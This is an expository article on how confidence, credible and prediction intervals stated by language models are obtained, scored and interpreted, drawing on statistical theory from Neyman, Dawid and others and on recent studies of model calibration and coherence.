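# Confidence intervals that AI systems report about their own answers, and what calibration requires of them

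## What an interval claims and how it is scored

Large language models answer many questions with a number: the population of a city, next quarter's inflation, the share of adults with high blood pressure. The number is seldom exactly right, so a user may also want a range and a level of confidence, such as "between 40 and 60, with 90% confidence". A stated interval is a range that a system gives for its own numerical answer, together with a confidence level. Weather services and epidemiologists have long published similar ranges, and statisticians have worked out how to check them. How far those checks apply to a language model's stated intervals depends on what the intervals mean.

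In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, to forecast the population of Montreal in 2027. The model gave about 4.76 million for the metropolitan area and added, unprompted, a "plausible range" of roughly 4.52 to 4.96 million, with no confidence level. Suppose the user had asked for a 90% interval and received the same bounds. The 2027 population will be a single figure, either inside the range or outside it, so the 90% can be true or false only if it describes how often something happens over many cases, or if it describes something other than the outcome.

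### Confidence, credible and prediction intervals

Statistics has three names for such ranges, and each goes with a different account of the 90%.

A prediction interval, such as the Montreal forecast, is a range for a value nobody has observed yet. The 90% means that when a forecaster makes many forecasts the same way, nine in ten outcomes fall inside their bounds.

In the strict sense, a confidence interval concerns a fixed but unknown quantity. For example, an agency might use a random sample of addresses to estimate how many people lived in Montreal on a given day last year. If it repeatedly drew a new sample and calculated a 90% confidence interval from each one, 90% of those intervals would contain the true population. The 90% describes the procedure, so under this definition nobody can say that the one interval the agency publishes has a 90% chance of being right.

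A credible interval is a range to which someone assigns a stated probability of containing an unknown quantity. If a demographer thinks there is a 5% chance that a population is below 4.52 million and a 5% chance that it is above 4.96 million, the range between those figures is the demographer's 90% credible interval, even if the count later falls outside it.

The strict confidence interval fits a language model worst, because it assumes a sample that could be drawn again, and GPT-5.1 drew no sample of Montrealers. If a user asked it the same question a hundred times, every answer would rest on the same training data and probably share the same error, so the ranges might all miss. Researchers therefore ask several hundred different questions and count how many ranges contain the answer. This is how one checks a prediction interval, and researchers do it even when the answers are settled facts.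 *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) points out that scoring a confidence interval like a prediction interval swaps what is fixed with what is random. Researchers who study statistical models tend to keep the two checks separate. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026), a study of models that predict from tables of data, checks confidence intervals against the underlying average and prediction intervals against the individual value observed.

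Work on language models uses these terms more loosely. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), a study of population statistics, gives a sample prompt that requests a "95% confidence interval" but calls the results credible intervals. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) refers to confidence intervals for order-of-magnitude puzzles, while Qin and Andriushchenko refer to prediction intervals for news forecasts. All three teams compute the share of questions whose true answer lies between the bounds. Most "confidence intervals" that models give for facts or forecasts are confidence intervals only in this loose sense.

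### Four ways to obtain an interval

The simplest way to get an interval from a model is to ask for one. Qin and Andriushchenko give the model a question, some background and the rule for settling the answer, then ask for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound at a given probability level. GPT-5.4's ranges contained the true value for 68% of questions when the prompt named no level, and for 75% when it specified 90%. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a test of time-series forecasting, collects only a median from language models, because asking for many quantiles (the values below which given shares of a distribution lie) caused formatting errors that persisted through repeated attempts. Hobor and colleagues had to discard a third of the replies from GPT-5-mini at its lowest reasoning setting because they did not contain three usable numbers. Most of the invalid replies in their study were refusals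 to estimate or requests for clarification, which may well have been sensible.

A second way to get an interval is to measure how much the model's answers vary, rather than rely on what it writes about its uncertainty. The user runs the same question many times with some randomness in the output and takes quantiles of the results. For a 90% interval from 100 runs, this means dropping about five answers at each end. The method takes a lot of compute, and the interval's width depends partly on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is.

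The same spread is sometimes available without repeated runs, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, or short piece of text. Epstein and colleagues used questions whose answers are powers of ten, so that a model only had to give the exponent. For the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania, the exponent is 13. They added up the probabilities of the candidate exponents, starting with the most likely, until the total passed the desired level, and took the lowest and highest exponents included as bounds. If a model gave 50% to 13, 30% to 12 and 15% to 14, the 90% interval would run from 12 to 14. Of the three commercial models in the main comparison, only GPT-4o-mini had an interface that exposed enough probabilities. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*,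 instead used the internal activations of Llama-2-7B as it reads a series of numbers. They trained a small network to predict from these activations the quantiles of the next number the model would generate. On synthetic series, the resulting 90% intervals contained about 91% of the values the model then produced. The intervals here predicted the model's own output well, but the result leaves open how often they contain the true next value.

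That reservation applies to sampling and token probabilities too. A model that gives the same wrong figure on every run has almost no spread, so its interval will be narrow and wrong. The remaining method is the only one that uses true answers. It takes bounds from any of the other methods and corrects them with past cases, usually by conformal prediction, which adjusts the bounds until they would have contained the truth often enough on earlier questions.

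### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

An interval's nominal level is the confidence claimed for it, written 1 − α, where α is the permitted rate of misses (0.1 for a 90% interval). Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value over a specified set of questions. To measure it on n questions, an evaluator counts the intervals whose bounds l and u contain the true value y, so that l ≤ y ≤ u, and divides by n. Calibration is agreement between nominal level and coverage, allowing for chance variation. On 100 independent questions, the coverage of a perfectly calibrated system's 90% intervals would typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points, and on 1,000 questions by about one.

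Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, ask for more than correct total coverage. A central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, so the truth should fall below it 5% of the time and above it 5% of the time. Intervals can have the right total coverage and still miss mostly on one side. On questions about an American health survey, the median estimate across the models that Hobor and colleagues tested was 18%, while the true median was 40.3%. If someone widened the intervals of such models until 90% of them contained the truth, the truth might still lie above the interval in nearly all the remaining misses.

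Intervals can have full coverage and still be useless, as when a system answers every question with "between minus infinity and infinity". Useful intervals also need sharpness, which means narrowness. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. One can measure the width of the Montreal range today, but one can't check its coverage until the count is done. They advise forecasters to be as sharp as possible subject to calibration, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, adopts the same aim for language models.

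A calibration plot shows coverage at several nominal levels. The nominal level is on the horizontal axis and the observed coverage is on the vertical axis, so a calibrated system lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the intervals are too narrow for their level, which is called overprecision, and points above it mean that they are too wide. The slope shows how much the requested level affects coverage. When Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for 90%, 95% and 99% intervals, the observed coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%, which is an almost flat line. In Qin and Andriushchenko's plot of three larger models at 80%, 90% and 95%, the intervals widen as the level rises, but too little, so the points fall further below the diagonal.

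### The interval score

To rank two systems, one needs a single number that takes account of both width and misses. The usual choice is the interval score, also called the Winkler score after the statistician Robert Winkler. For bounds l and u and a true value y it is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer bound, if y lies outside)

and lower is better. For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20. An interval of 40 to 60 scores 20, its width, if the truth is 50. If the truth is 65, it misses by 5 and scores 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. An interval of 30 to 70 scores 40 in either case.

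Which interval is better depends on how often the truth is 65. If that happens one time in four, the narrow interval averages ¾ × 20 + ¼ × 120 = 45 and does worse than the wide one. If it happens one time in ten, the narrow interval averages 30 and does better. *FinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial forecasts, calls the two faults that the score penalizes "cowardice" (too wide) and "recklessness" (too narrow, and wrong). The score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the 5% and 95% quantiles it actually believes. In the one-in-four case those quantiles are 50 and 65, and the interval between them scores 15 whichever value comes up, much better than either of the other two intervals.

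Intervals with better coverage can still score worse. At the 90% level, the intervals that GPT-4o-mini wrote when asked covered 63% of the answers and scored 27.92 on average, while those built from its token probabilities covered 85% and scored 33.32 (lower scores are better). The second set's extra width, or the distance of its remaining misses, added more to the score than its additional hits removed. Scores at different levels are not comparable, since the multiplier grows from 20 at 90% to 200 at 99%. The intervals that GPT-4o-mini wrote at 99% scored 237.57 on average, with almost the same coverage as at 90%.

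The score is in the units of the question, so averaging scores is a problem when answers differ greatly in size. The Montreal range is 440,000 people wide, while a range of 250 to 270 for the deaths in an air crash is 20 wide. In a plain average, the first width would count 22,000 times as much as the second, and a few questions with large answers would mostly determine the result of a benchmark of a thousand mixed questions. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of both bounds and the true value before applying the formula. The width becomes log u − log l, which depends only on the ratio of the bounds. With natural logarithms, it is 0.093 for Montreal and 0.077 for the crash. Epstein and colleagues don't need this step because their answers are already exponents.

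Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, make the general case for this practice. Errors on a logarithmic scale are approximately relative errors, and the score stays proper under any strictly monotonic transformation, one that preserves the order of the numbers. Because zero has no logarithm, Bosse and colleagues add a small constant first. The choice of scale changed the ranking of models on European COVID-19 forecasts, and the worked example shows the same effect. On logarithms, with the truth at 65 one time in four, the interval of 40 to 60 averages about 0.81 and that of 30 to 70 about 0.85, so the narrow interval now wins. The honest interval of 50 to 65 still scores best, at 0.26. Propriety guarantees only that the best interval is the honest one, so the order of the others can change with the scale.

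There are three views of what the 90% on the Montreal range would mean, and this arithmetic doesn't settle which is right. The first is that the range reports a degree of belief, and the 90% is a probability that the model in some sense holds. The second is that the range makes a claim about a long run of answers, which coverage can support or refute. The third treats the model's bounds as a starting point that needs a guarantee from outside the model. Four questions divide these views. Two are about the models: how often their intervals contain the true value, and whether a model can detect its own error and learn to report it. The other two are about how useful coverage is, which depends on whether an average over many questions is informative about a single answer, and whether coverage lasts when the questions, the models or their uses change.

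## The view that a stated interval reports a degree of belief

For a subjective Bayesian, a probability measures how strongly someone believes something given their evidence. On this view, a 90% range for Montreal's population in 2027 is a credible interval, and it is meaningful even if nobody ever makes a similar forecast. The percentage also helps users judge how far to rely on the range. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, pointed out that a forecast high of 70 to 76°F could be almost certain to be right in settled weather but have only a 50% chance in changeable weather, and that users can't tell which unless the forecaster adds a probability.

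The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would willingly buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A forecaster who states a 90% interval would trade a ticket that pays if the true value falls inside the interval for 90 cents. The forecaster is coherent if no combination of trades at their own prices is certain to lose money, and the ordinary laws of probability follow from that condition. Someone who priced "inside" at 90 cents and "outside" at 20 cents would pay $1.10 for the two tickets and lose 10 cents, because exactly one of them pays $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

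Coherence requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other, but not to be accurate. The statistician Joseph Kadane gave the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. Those beliefs are coherent, even though they will soon turn out to be wrong.

### Dawid's theorem

Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster must be certain that its intervals will have good coverage over time. In his example, a forecaster in Denver issues a 75% credible interval each day for the next day's highest temperature, having seen how all the earlier forecasts turned out. The forecaster has a single probability distribution over everything that might happen and updates it on what it learns each day. A checker then picks days on which to count hits, using any rule that relies only on what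 the forecaster knew when making the forecast, such as "only Mondays" or "only days after a miss". If the rule picks infinitely many days, the forecaster must give probability one to the share of hits on those days approaching 75%.

The proof for intervals is short. The forecaster constructs every interval to have a 75% chance of a hit, whatever has happened before. From the forecaster's standpoint, hits therefore behave like independent tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. By the law of large numbers, the forecaster should expect the share of hits to approach 75% as the number of intervals grows.

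The general theorem also covers forecasts whose probability changes from day to day. Let Y be 1 if the day's event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability announced the day before. The error Y − p has an expected value of zero given everything known when the forecaster announced p. Dawid divides the error on the nth selected day by n and adds up the results. The running total is a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is its present value. Its variance stays below π²/24, because each error has a variance of at most 1/4 and the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to π²/6. A martingale with bounded variance converges with probability one, and a standard lemma then shows that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

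Every probability in this argument is the forecaster's own degree of belief. The theorem describes what a coherent person must expect about Denver's weather, but the actual weather may turn out differently.

Dawid considered this damaging to coherence as a standard. Suppose that over many years 80% of the temperatures come out above the forecaster's medians. An outsider would conclude that the forecasts run low. A coherent forecaster can't, because they have already taken the record into account and still give tomorrow's temperature an even chance of exceeding their median. As Dawid put it, "If you wish to recalibrate sequential forecasts, you are being incoherent." The theorem also conflicts with the principle that nothing possible should get a probability of zero, which the statistician Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule, because a coherent forecaster gives zero probability to lasting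 miscalibration, which is clearly possible. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical program, which they would adjust or drop once its predictions failed. He admitted that he couldn't guarantee the adjusted forecasts would do any better.

Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem but disputed the conclusion Dawid drew from it. To have such a distribution, a forecaster would need to have decided in advance how to respond to every possible record of data and every new meteorological theory. No person can do this, and someone who had done it would have no reason to change those decisions when one of those records occurred. A language model with fixed weights comes closer to meeting this requirement, because its weights determine in advance how it will respond to any prompt, but nothing ensures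 that those responses are coherent with one another.

### Weather that defeats any forecaster

Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some coherent distribution would be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no such distribution exists. For any forecaster, he constructs a case in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast. When the forecast probability x is at most ½, it rains with probability x + ½, and when x is above ½, it rains with probability 1 − x. It then rains 80% of the time after forecasts of 30%, and 25% of the time after forecasts of 75%. The frequency of rain doesn't match the forecast at any level.

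Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, credits the result that no system can be calibrated on every sequence to Oakes and to a comment that Dawid published the same year as Oakes. Belot also gives a version without chance, in which it snows exactly on the days when the forecast probability of snow is below one half. In a simpler construction for intervals, the temperature is one degree above the upper bound every day, so coverage is zero at any nominal level.

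How much this matters depends on how common such sequences are. The statistician Mark Schervish showed that every forecasting system fails on uncountably many of them. Dawid replied that the sequences on which all computable systems fail must still be sparse, since every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of zero. Belot then proved that each system fails on typical sequences, in the topological sense of "typical". Dawid's reply again relies on the forecaster's own probabilities, and the topological sense of "typical" is unrelated to how often real data take such a form. Montreal's population doesn't change in response to a forecast, although a market price might. The constructions do show that coherence cannot guarantee that intervals will have the right coverage, so anyone who wants to know whether they do has to check.

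### Objections to calibration as a measure of quality

Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, instead located the problem in calibration. He argued that calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another, because every coherent forecaster is almost sure of being calibrated in the long run. This argument holds from the forecaster's point of view, but a user with a record of hits and misses need not share the forecaster's certainty.

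His objection to calibration in the short run is harder to answer. A forecaster judged by calibration has a reason to misreport. A forecaster in Denver could issue the same range every day in July, chosen because it held 75% of July highs over the past thirty years. Coverage would be close to 75% even if the forecaster ignored a cold front due the next day. A system could even reach exactly 90% coverage on a hundred questions by giving unlimited ranges for ninety of them and ranges certain to miss for the other ten. A proper score, such as the interval score, removes this incentive.

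Seidenfeld also objected to calculating a correction from a survey of questions without considering how the questions are connected. For example, population forecasts for Montreal, Toronto and Ottawa may all rest on one assumption about immigration. If that assumption is wrong, the intervals may all miss, so a hundred such questions provide much less information than a hundred unrelated ones.

Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, proved that if a correction depends only on the stated probability and always turns coherent probabilities into coherent probabilities, it can't change any of them. For example, if a forecaster's 50% intervals contain the truth only 30% of the time, someone might propose to read every "50%" from this forecaster as 30%. But the forecaster also gives 50% to the truth lying outside the interval. The rule turns that into 30% as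 well, so the two probabilities add up to only 60%. In general, if n mutually exclusive events cover every possibility and each has probability 1/n, their corrected values must be equal and add up to one, so each must stay at 1/n. The probability that one of k of these events happens is the sum of their probabilities, so k/n can't change either.

This proof does not apply to widening every interval, because widening treats "inside" and "outside" differently. Kadane and Fischhoff say simple relabelling could still be defended if the original numbers were never probabilities, which they may not have been, but only responses on a scale that looks like a probability scale. They add that few calibration studies check whether the numbers are probabilities.

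### How well people's intervals have done

Murphy and Winkler tested four forecasters at the National Weather Service office in Denver, who had on average 26 years of forecasting experience and almost six years of practice with probabilities. Two of them chose the width of 50% and 75% intervals for high and low temperatures. The share of these intervals that contained the actual temperature matched the stated probabilities very closely, and the intervals were much narrower than ones derived from past climate. The other two forecasters chose probabilities for intervals with a fixed width of 5°F or 9°F. Their probabilities were considerably higher than the share of intervals that contained the actual temperature. Because each group had only two people, the difference could come from the format or from the forecasters.

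Most other people do much worse. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed studies in which people gave bounds for uncertain quantities, often the 1% and 99% quantiles, which form a 98% interval. Only 2% of true values should fall outside such an interval, but 20% to 50% did. They called the bias "nearly universal", with weather forecasters as the apparent exception, and couldn't say whether the forecasters owed their success to training, experience, special instructions or the kind of quantity. A few studies found that practice helped somewhat. The Denver forecasters learned the right answer within a day or so of each forecast. Kadane and Fischhoff recommend this kind of prompt, unambiguous feedback over any later correction.

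The people who gave narrow intervals may have been sincere. If so, their intervals accurately reported their beliefs and would meet a standard that requires only sincerity and coherence. Counting how often the intervals contained the true value separated these people from the forecasters.

### Whether a language model has credences

The belief view is harder to apply to a language model than to a meteorologist, because nobody doubts that a meteorologist has beliefs. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, conclude that most researchers who write about a model's confidence mean literally that the model has a credence. A credence is an internal degree of belief that helps to explain what the model does. They consider it plausible but undecided that such credences exist. One piece of evidence for them is that researchers can train a small network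 to predict from a model's internal activations, better than chance, whether a sentence the model is processing is true. The activations therefore carry some information about truth, but this information might not function as a belief or come in degrees.

Keeling and Street also argue that the usual measurements could miss a model's credences even if it has them. Their objections apply to all three ways of getting an interval from a model without using true answers:

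- **Written reports.** The model produces them by random sampling, so it could have written a different figure. Training on human text would also teach it to write plausible statements of confidence whether or not it had any.
- **Repeated answers.** Because the spread depends on temperature and other sampling settings, Keeling and Street suggest settings that leave the model's learned probabilities unchanged, but they find no positive reason why the spread should then equal a credence.
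- **Token probabilities.** These attach to pieces of text, while a credence attaches to a claim. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same thing, and two wordings of one question can produce different probabilities.

The token problem also applies to numbers, since the same answer can be written as "4.5 million" or "4,500,000". The order-of-magnitude puzzles of Epstein and colleagues avoid part of this problem because each exponent stands for one answer, but rewording the puzzle could still change the probabilities.

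*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a less demanding account of belief, under which a system has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough. If a model acts as though it holds a belief, a single number for the belief's strength should roughly predict the model's answers to many different questions that depend on that belief. The study found that the probabilities models state are fairly good measurements of this number, especially in highly capable models. This finding weakens the case against written reports for readers who accept the account of belief. It doesn't show that the beliefs are accurate, and a stated probability for one claim is a simpler report than a pair of bounds.

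### Whether the reports are coherent

If a model's intervals report credences, its central 95% interval must contain its central 90% interval, because the 95% interval runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile. Suppose the 95% interval lies inside the 90% interval instead. A bettor could sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the answer falls in the narrow range for 95 cents, and buy the same kind of ticket on the wide range for 90. Whenever the narrow ticket pays out, the wide one does too, so the bettor keeps at least five cents. Strict confidence intervals don't have to nest, but *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025) quotes an earlier statistician who called failing to nest "theoretically permissible, but practically undesirable".

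A study by Epstein and colleagues suggests that language models break the rule. GPT-4o-mini's 95% intervals contained the true value less often than its 90% intervals did. If it answered the same questions at both levels, some of the 95% intervals must have left out a true value that the 90% interval for the same question contained.

An interval that reports a belief must also describe the same range when the units change. If a driver's central 90% interval for a car's fuel economy is 10 to 20 kilometres per litre, it must also be 5 to 10 litres per 100 kilometres. A system that always reports its best guess plus or minus a third doesn't meet this requirement. For a guess of 15 kilometres per litre it gives 10 to 20, but for the equivalent 6.7 litres per 100 kilometres it gives 4.4 to 8.9 rather than 5 to 10. *Random Variables aren't Random* (2025) uses much the same pair of units to show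 that an estimator that is unbiased in one unit is biased in the other.

Even before a model states an interval, its single-number answer can change when the prompt expresses the same quantity in another form. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) found that answers stayed the same in 85% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, and that a Mistral model made 265 errors of an exact power of ten. An interval around an answer that far off would probably miss the true value at any reasonable width. Stated confidence can also depend on the scale used to report it. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models prefer round numbers even on odd scales such as 0 to 73, and that GPT-5.2's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well on a scale of 60 to 100 than on a scale of 0 to 100.

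The broadest of these tests is CoherenceBench, from *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026). It covers confidence in factual answers and includes no intervals. The main experiments measured the confidence of Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, in three ways. The team asked the model for a probability, recorded the probability it gave the token "True" when judging its own answer, and sampled 16 answers to see how many agreed.

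A model's confidence in competing answers to one question should add up to one. The model's written probabilities missed that total by about five on average, because it was nearly certain of whichever answer it had just given. Another test used questions with two steps, such as the birth year of a film's director. Confidence shouldn't fall when the question names the director, because that makes it easier. Confidence measured by agreement among the 16 samples fell on 31% of questions. The model's direct reports broke this rule on only 4.9%, which Matta and colleagues attribute to saturation, since confidences that are almost all close to one leave little room for a difference. On smaller samples, five other models broke the rule on between 14% and 40% of questions.

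The 31% probably overstates the incoherence, for two reasons that don't apply to the probabilities that add up to six. Suppose a model is sure that a certain man directed the film and was born in 1950, but the director was a woman whose birth year it doesn't know. It will be confident about the full question and unsure once the prompt names her. The test counts this as a violation, although the two beliefs are consistent. With sixteen samples, chance can also produce a violation when two levels of confidence are close.

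Matta and colleagues conclude that current confidence estimates "cannot be interpreted as coherent probabilities". That is fair for the models they tested, none of which was a leading model in 2026. Other studies suggest that coherence is a matter of degree. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update their probabilities more consistently when given new evidence. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measured how much a bettor could win from a model's stock forecasts. It found that coherence varies more than accuracy and depends strongly on how the researcher asks for the forecasts. Reasoning only partly fixes the incoherence. When Matta and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to think step by step, the mismatch between its confidence in two-step questions and in their parts fell from 0.244 to 0.144, but rewording a question changed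 its confidence almost as much as before.

### Forming intervals as beliefs and judging them by frequencies

We can use a model's intervals without first settling whether it has beliefs. In *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, Andrew Gelman (2026) takes up Donald Rubin's decades-old point that Bayesian methods produce inferences from data and assumptions, while frequentist methods evaluate inferences, wherever they came from. Murphy and Winkler combined the two when they asked for degrees of belief and then counted hits.

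Gelman adds that Bayesian intervals always have the right coverage on average when both the unknown quantities and the data come from the distributions the Bayesian assumed. This is close to Dawid's theorem, and Gelman calls such results trivial. An informative check has to average over something else, such as real cases or a different but reasonable set of assumptions. In his view, anyone who wants to compare methods must do this and defend their choice of what to average over. He rejects some standard frequentist tests because they average over situations that almost never arise. For a language model, the choice is which questions to count, since the same model could have good coverage on city populations and poor coverage on elections.

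## The view that a stated interval makes a claim about a long run of answers

On the frequentist view, the 90% attached to an interval is a claim about how often the procedure that produced it captures the true value over many uses. This view differs from the belief view when a reporter is sincere but wrong. Berger (2022), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, imagines a widely used program for calculating intervals. It reports 90% confidence on average, but only 70% of its intervals turn out to contain the true value. Berger calls such a program very misleading. He would say the same of a Bayesian program that faithfully recorded its users' overconfident opinions.

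Miscalibrated intervals harm the people who act on them. A shopkeeper who stocks enough to meet the upper end of a central 90% interval for daily demand expects to run out on one day in twenty. If the intervals hold only 70% of the time, with misses equally common on both sides, the shop will run out on three days in twenty, whether or not the forecaster believed the intervals.

### Neyman's construction

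The statistician Jerzy Neyman set out the theory behind this view in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), which treats an unknown quantity as a constant. The average income of Londoners in 1935, for example, had one value, so the probability that it lay between £100 and £300 was either zero or one. A probability such as 90% has to describe something that varies. In a survey, the sample varies, and so do the bounds of the interval, which the statistician calculates from the sample.

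To construct a 90% interval, the statistician takes each possible true value and picks a set of samples that would include the one drawn 90% of the time if that value were true. After drawing the actual sample, the statistician reports every value whose set includes it. The reported values include the true one exactly when the sample is in the true value's set, which happens 90% of the time, whatever the true value is.

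An example in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (Neyman, 1977) can be restated in terms of buses. Suppose a bus leaves every θ minutes, and a passenger who doesn't know θ arrives at random on ten days and notes each wait. Each wait is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and θ. The longest wait is shorter than θ/1.26 only if all ten are, which has a probability of (1/1.26)¹⁰, or about 10%. So about 90% of the time, the longest wait is between θ/1.26 and θ, which means that θ is between the longest wait and 1.26 times that wait. A passenger whose longest wait was 15 minutes would report a 90% confidence interval of 15 to 18.9 minutes.

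Once the passenger has those two numbers, nothing random is left in the calculation. Neyman compared the statistician to the owner of a roulette table, who knows how often the bank will win over many games, however people choose to bet. Once the ball has stopped on a number, that knowledge doesn't help the owner guess who bet on it.

Neyman accepted that two statisticians using different valid procedures could report intervals of 1 to 3 and 4 to 5 from the same data. At least one interval must be wrong, but the theory only lets the user compare how the two procedures perform in the long run. Neyman also knew of no theory that supported reporting only the overlap when two intervals overlap. Two 90% procedures each miss 10% of the time, so one or both miss at most 20% of the time, and the overlap contains the truth at least 80% of the time. Anyone who reported the overlap of two AI systems'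 90% intervals could therefore guarantee only 80% coverage, even if both systems were perfectly calibrated.

### Imagined repetitions and actual use

Textbooks usually explain the 90% by asking the reader to imagine the same survey many times over, with the true value held fixed. In practice people use a procedure once on each of many different problems. Berger calls the textbook standard procedural frequentism and the practical one empirical frequentism, and he regards the empirical version as the gold standard. It compares two averages over N actual uses. If the ith interval comes with a confidence of 1 − αᵢ, the condition is that

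(average of the 1 − αᵢ) − (share of the N intervals that contain their true values) → 0 as N grows.

Many statisticians also accept a negative difference, meaning that the intervals hold more often than reported. The condition refers only to reports and results, so an auditor can check it against a list of past intervals and answers without asking what the reporter believed. Bayarri and Berger (2004), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, argue that Bayesians should accept the condition too. A Bayesian may expect to satisfy it automatically by analysing each problem well, but something has gone wrong if 90% credible intervals hold only 70% of the time.

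Textbook intervals meet the condition because of the law of large numbers. For each problem, the difference is the stated confidence minus 1 if the interval contains the true value, or minus 0 if it doesn't. With 90% intervals, the difference is −0.1 nine times in ten and +0.9 one time in ten, so its expected value is zero. Its variance is at most 1/4 at any confidence level. If the problems are independent, the average difference over N problems has a variance of at most 1/(4N), so it approaches zero as N grows.

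The problems don't have to resemble one another. One can be about buses and the next about blood sugar, and their confidence levels can differ, as long as each interval had its stated chance of containing the true value before the data were collected. Neyman complained in 1977 that he kept hearing applied statisticians say the long run must consist of repeated samples from one population. Dawid's theorem uses similar arithmetic, but its probabilities are the forecaster's opinions, whereas the probabilities here come from random sampling.

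The statistician Judith Rousseau (2023), in a discussion of Berger's paper, finds the definition of the empirical standard vague, and Berger himself says that many versions are possible. The standard can miss errors when a system reports several confidence levels. Suppose a system gives equal numbers of 50% and 90% intervals, and both kinds contain the correct answer 70% of the time. Its average reported confidence and its coverage are both 70%, so it meets the standard even though both stated levels are wrong. An auditor can catch this by checking each level separately.

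Deciding which problems belong in the average is harder. Bayarri and Berger examine a common type of 95% interval for a proportion, estimated from 50 cases. Its coverage is 100% when the true proportion is zero, but only 88.4% when it is 0.049. Someone who judged the procedure by its worst case would call this an 88.4% interval. Bayarri and Berger would keep the 95% label, because the proportions will differ across a series of real problems, and average coverage over even a modest spread of them stays close to 95%. Their judgement depends on an assumption about the problems people will bring. That assumption matters more for a language model, whose coverage could differ far more between kinds of question.

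### Drawing the data again

A language model that has a dataset and statistical software can apply Neyman's argument directly. If a user asks it to estimate average income from a household survey, the model can compute a 95% interval with the textbook formula. The 95% is then the share of new samples of households for which the formula would give an interval containing the true average.

However, the formula guarantees 95% coverage only when the model applies it correctly. If the model does so nine times in ten, and otherwise reads the wrong column and misses the true value, its coverage is 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%. If half of the wrong-column intervals happened to contain the true value, coverage would be 90.5%. Finding the actual coverage requires testing the model and the formula together on data where the true value is known.

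Even with a correct formula, a model's intervals can also miss too often if it decides how to apply the formula after seeing the results. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on randomized experiments built from real databases. The treatment had no effect, so any interval that excluded zero was a miss. Eleven language models each analysed 240 of these experiments. They had ten rounds to change the analysis after seeing the estimated effect and its 95% interval, and then chose which analysis to report. The reported intervals missed 11.1% of the time instead of 5%. Intervals from the first analysis each model proposed, before seeing any results, missed 7.5% of the time.

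As a remedy, the team proposes splitting the data into batches and locking the analysis of each batch before revealing its outcomes. The models can still learn from a batch, but only to improve how they analyse later ones. With this rule, the miss rate was 6.8%, about the same as without any search. Neyman credited the French mathematician Émile Borel with the underlying principle that one must choose a test before examining the results.

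### Asking the same question again

Most questions that people ask a language model involve no sample that anyone could redraw, but a user can easily repeat the question. Suppose a model has learned the wrong population for a city, 2.0 million instead of 3.0 million. A hundred runs might all give answers between 1.9 and 2.1 million, so an interval built from them would miss the true figure, and so would one built from another hundred. The agreement supports the claim that the model's next answer will probably fall in that range, but it doesn't support any claim about the city.

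Studies of questions with a single correct answer suggest that errors of this kind are common. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, found that when leading models missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong option in all five runs. Using the majority answer from five runs instead of the first answer raised GPT-5's score by only 18 questions out of 1,037. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. However, the record of which model version produced those answers was incomplete.

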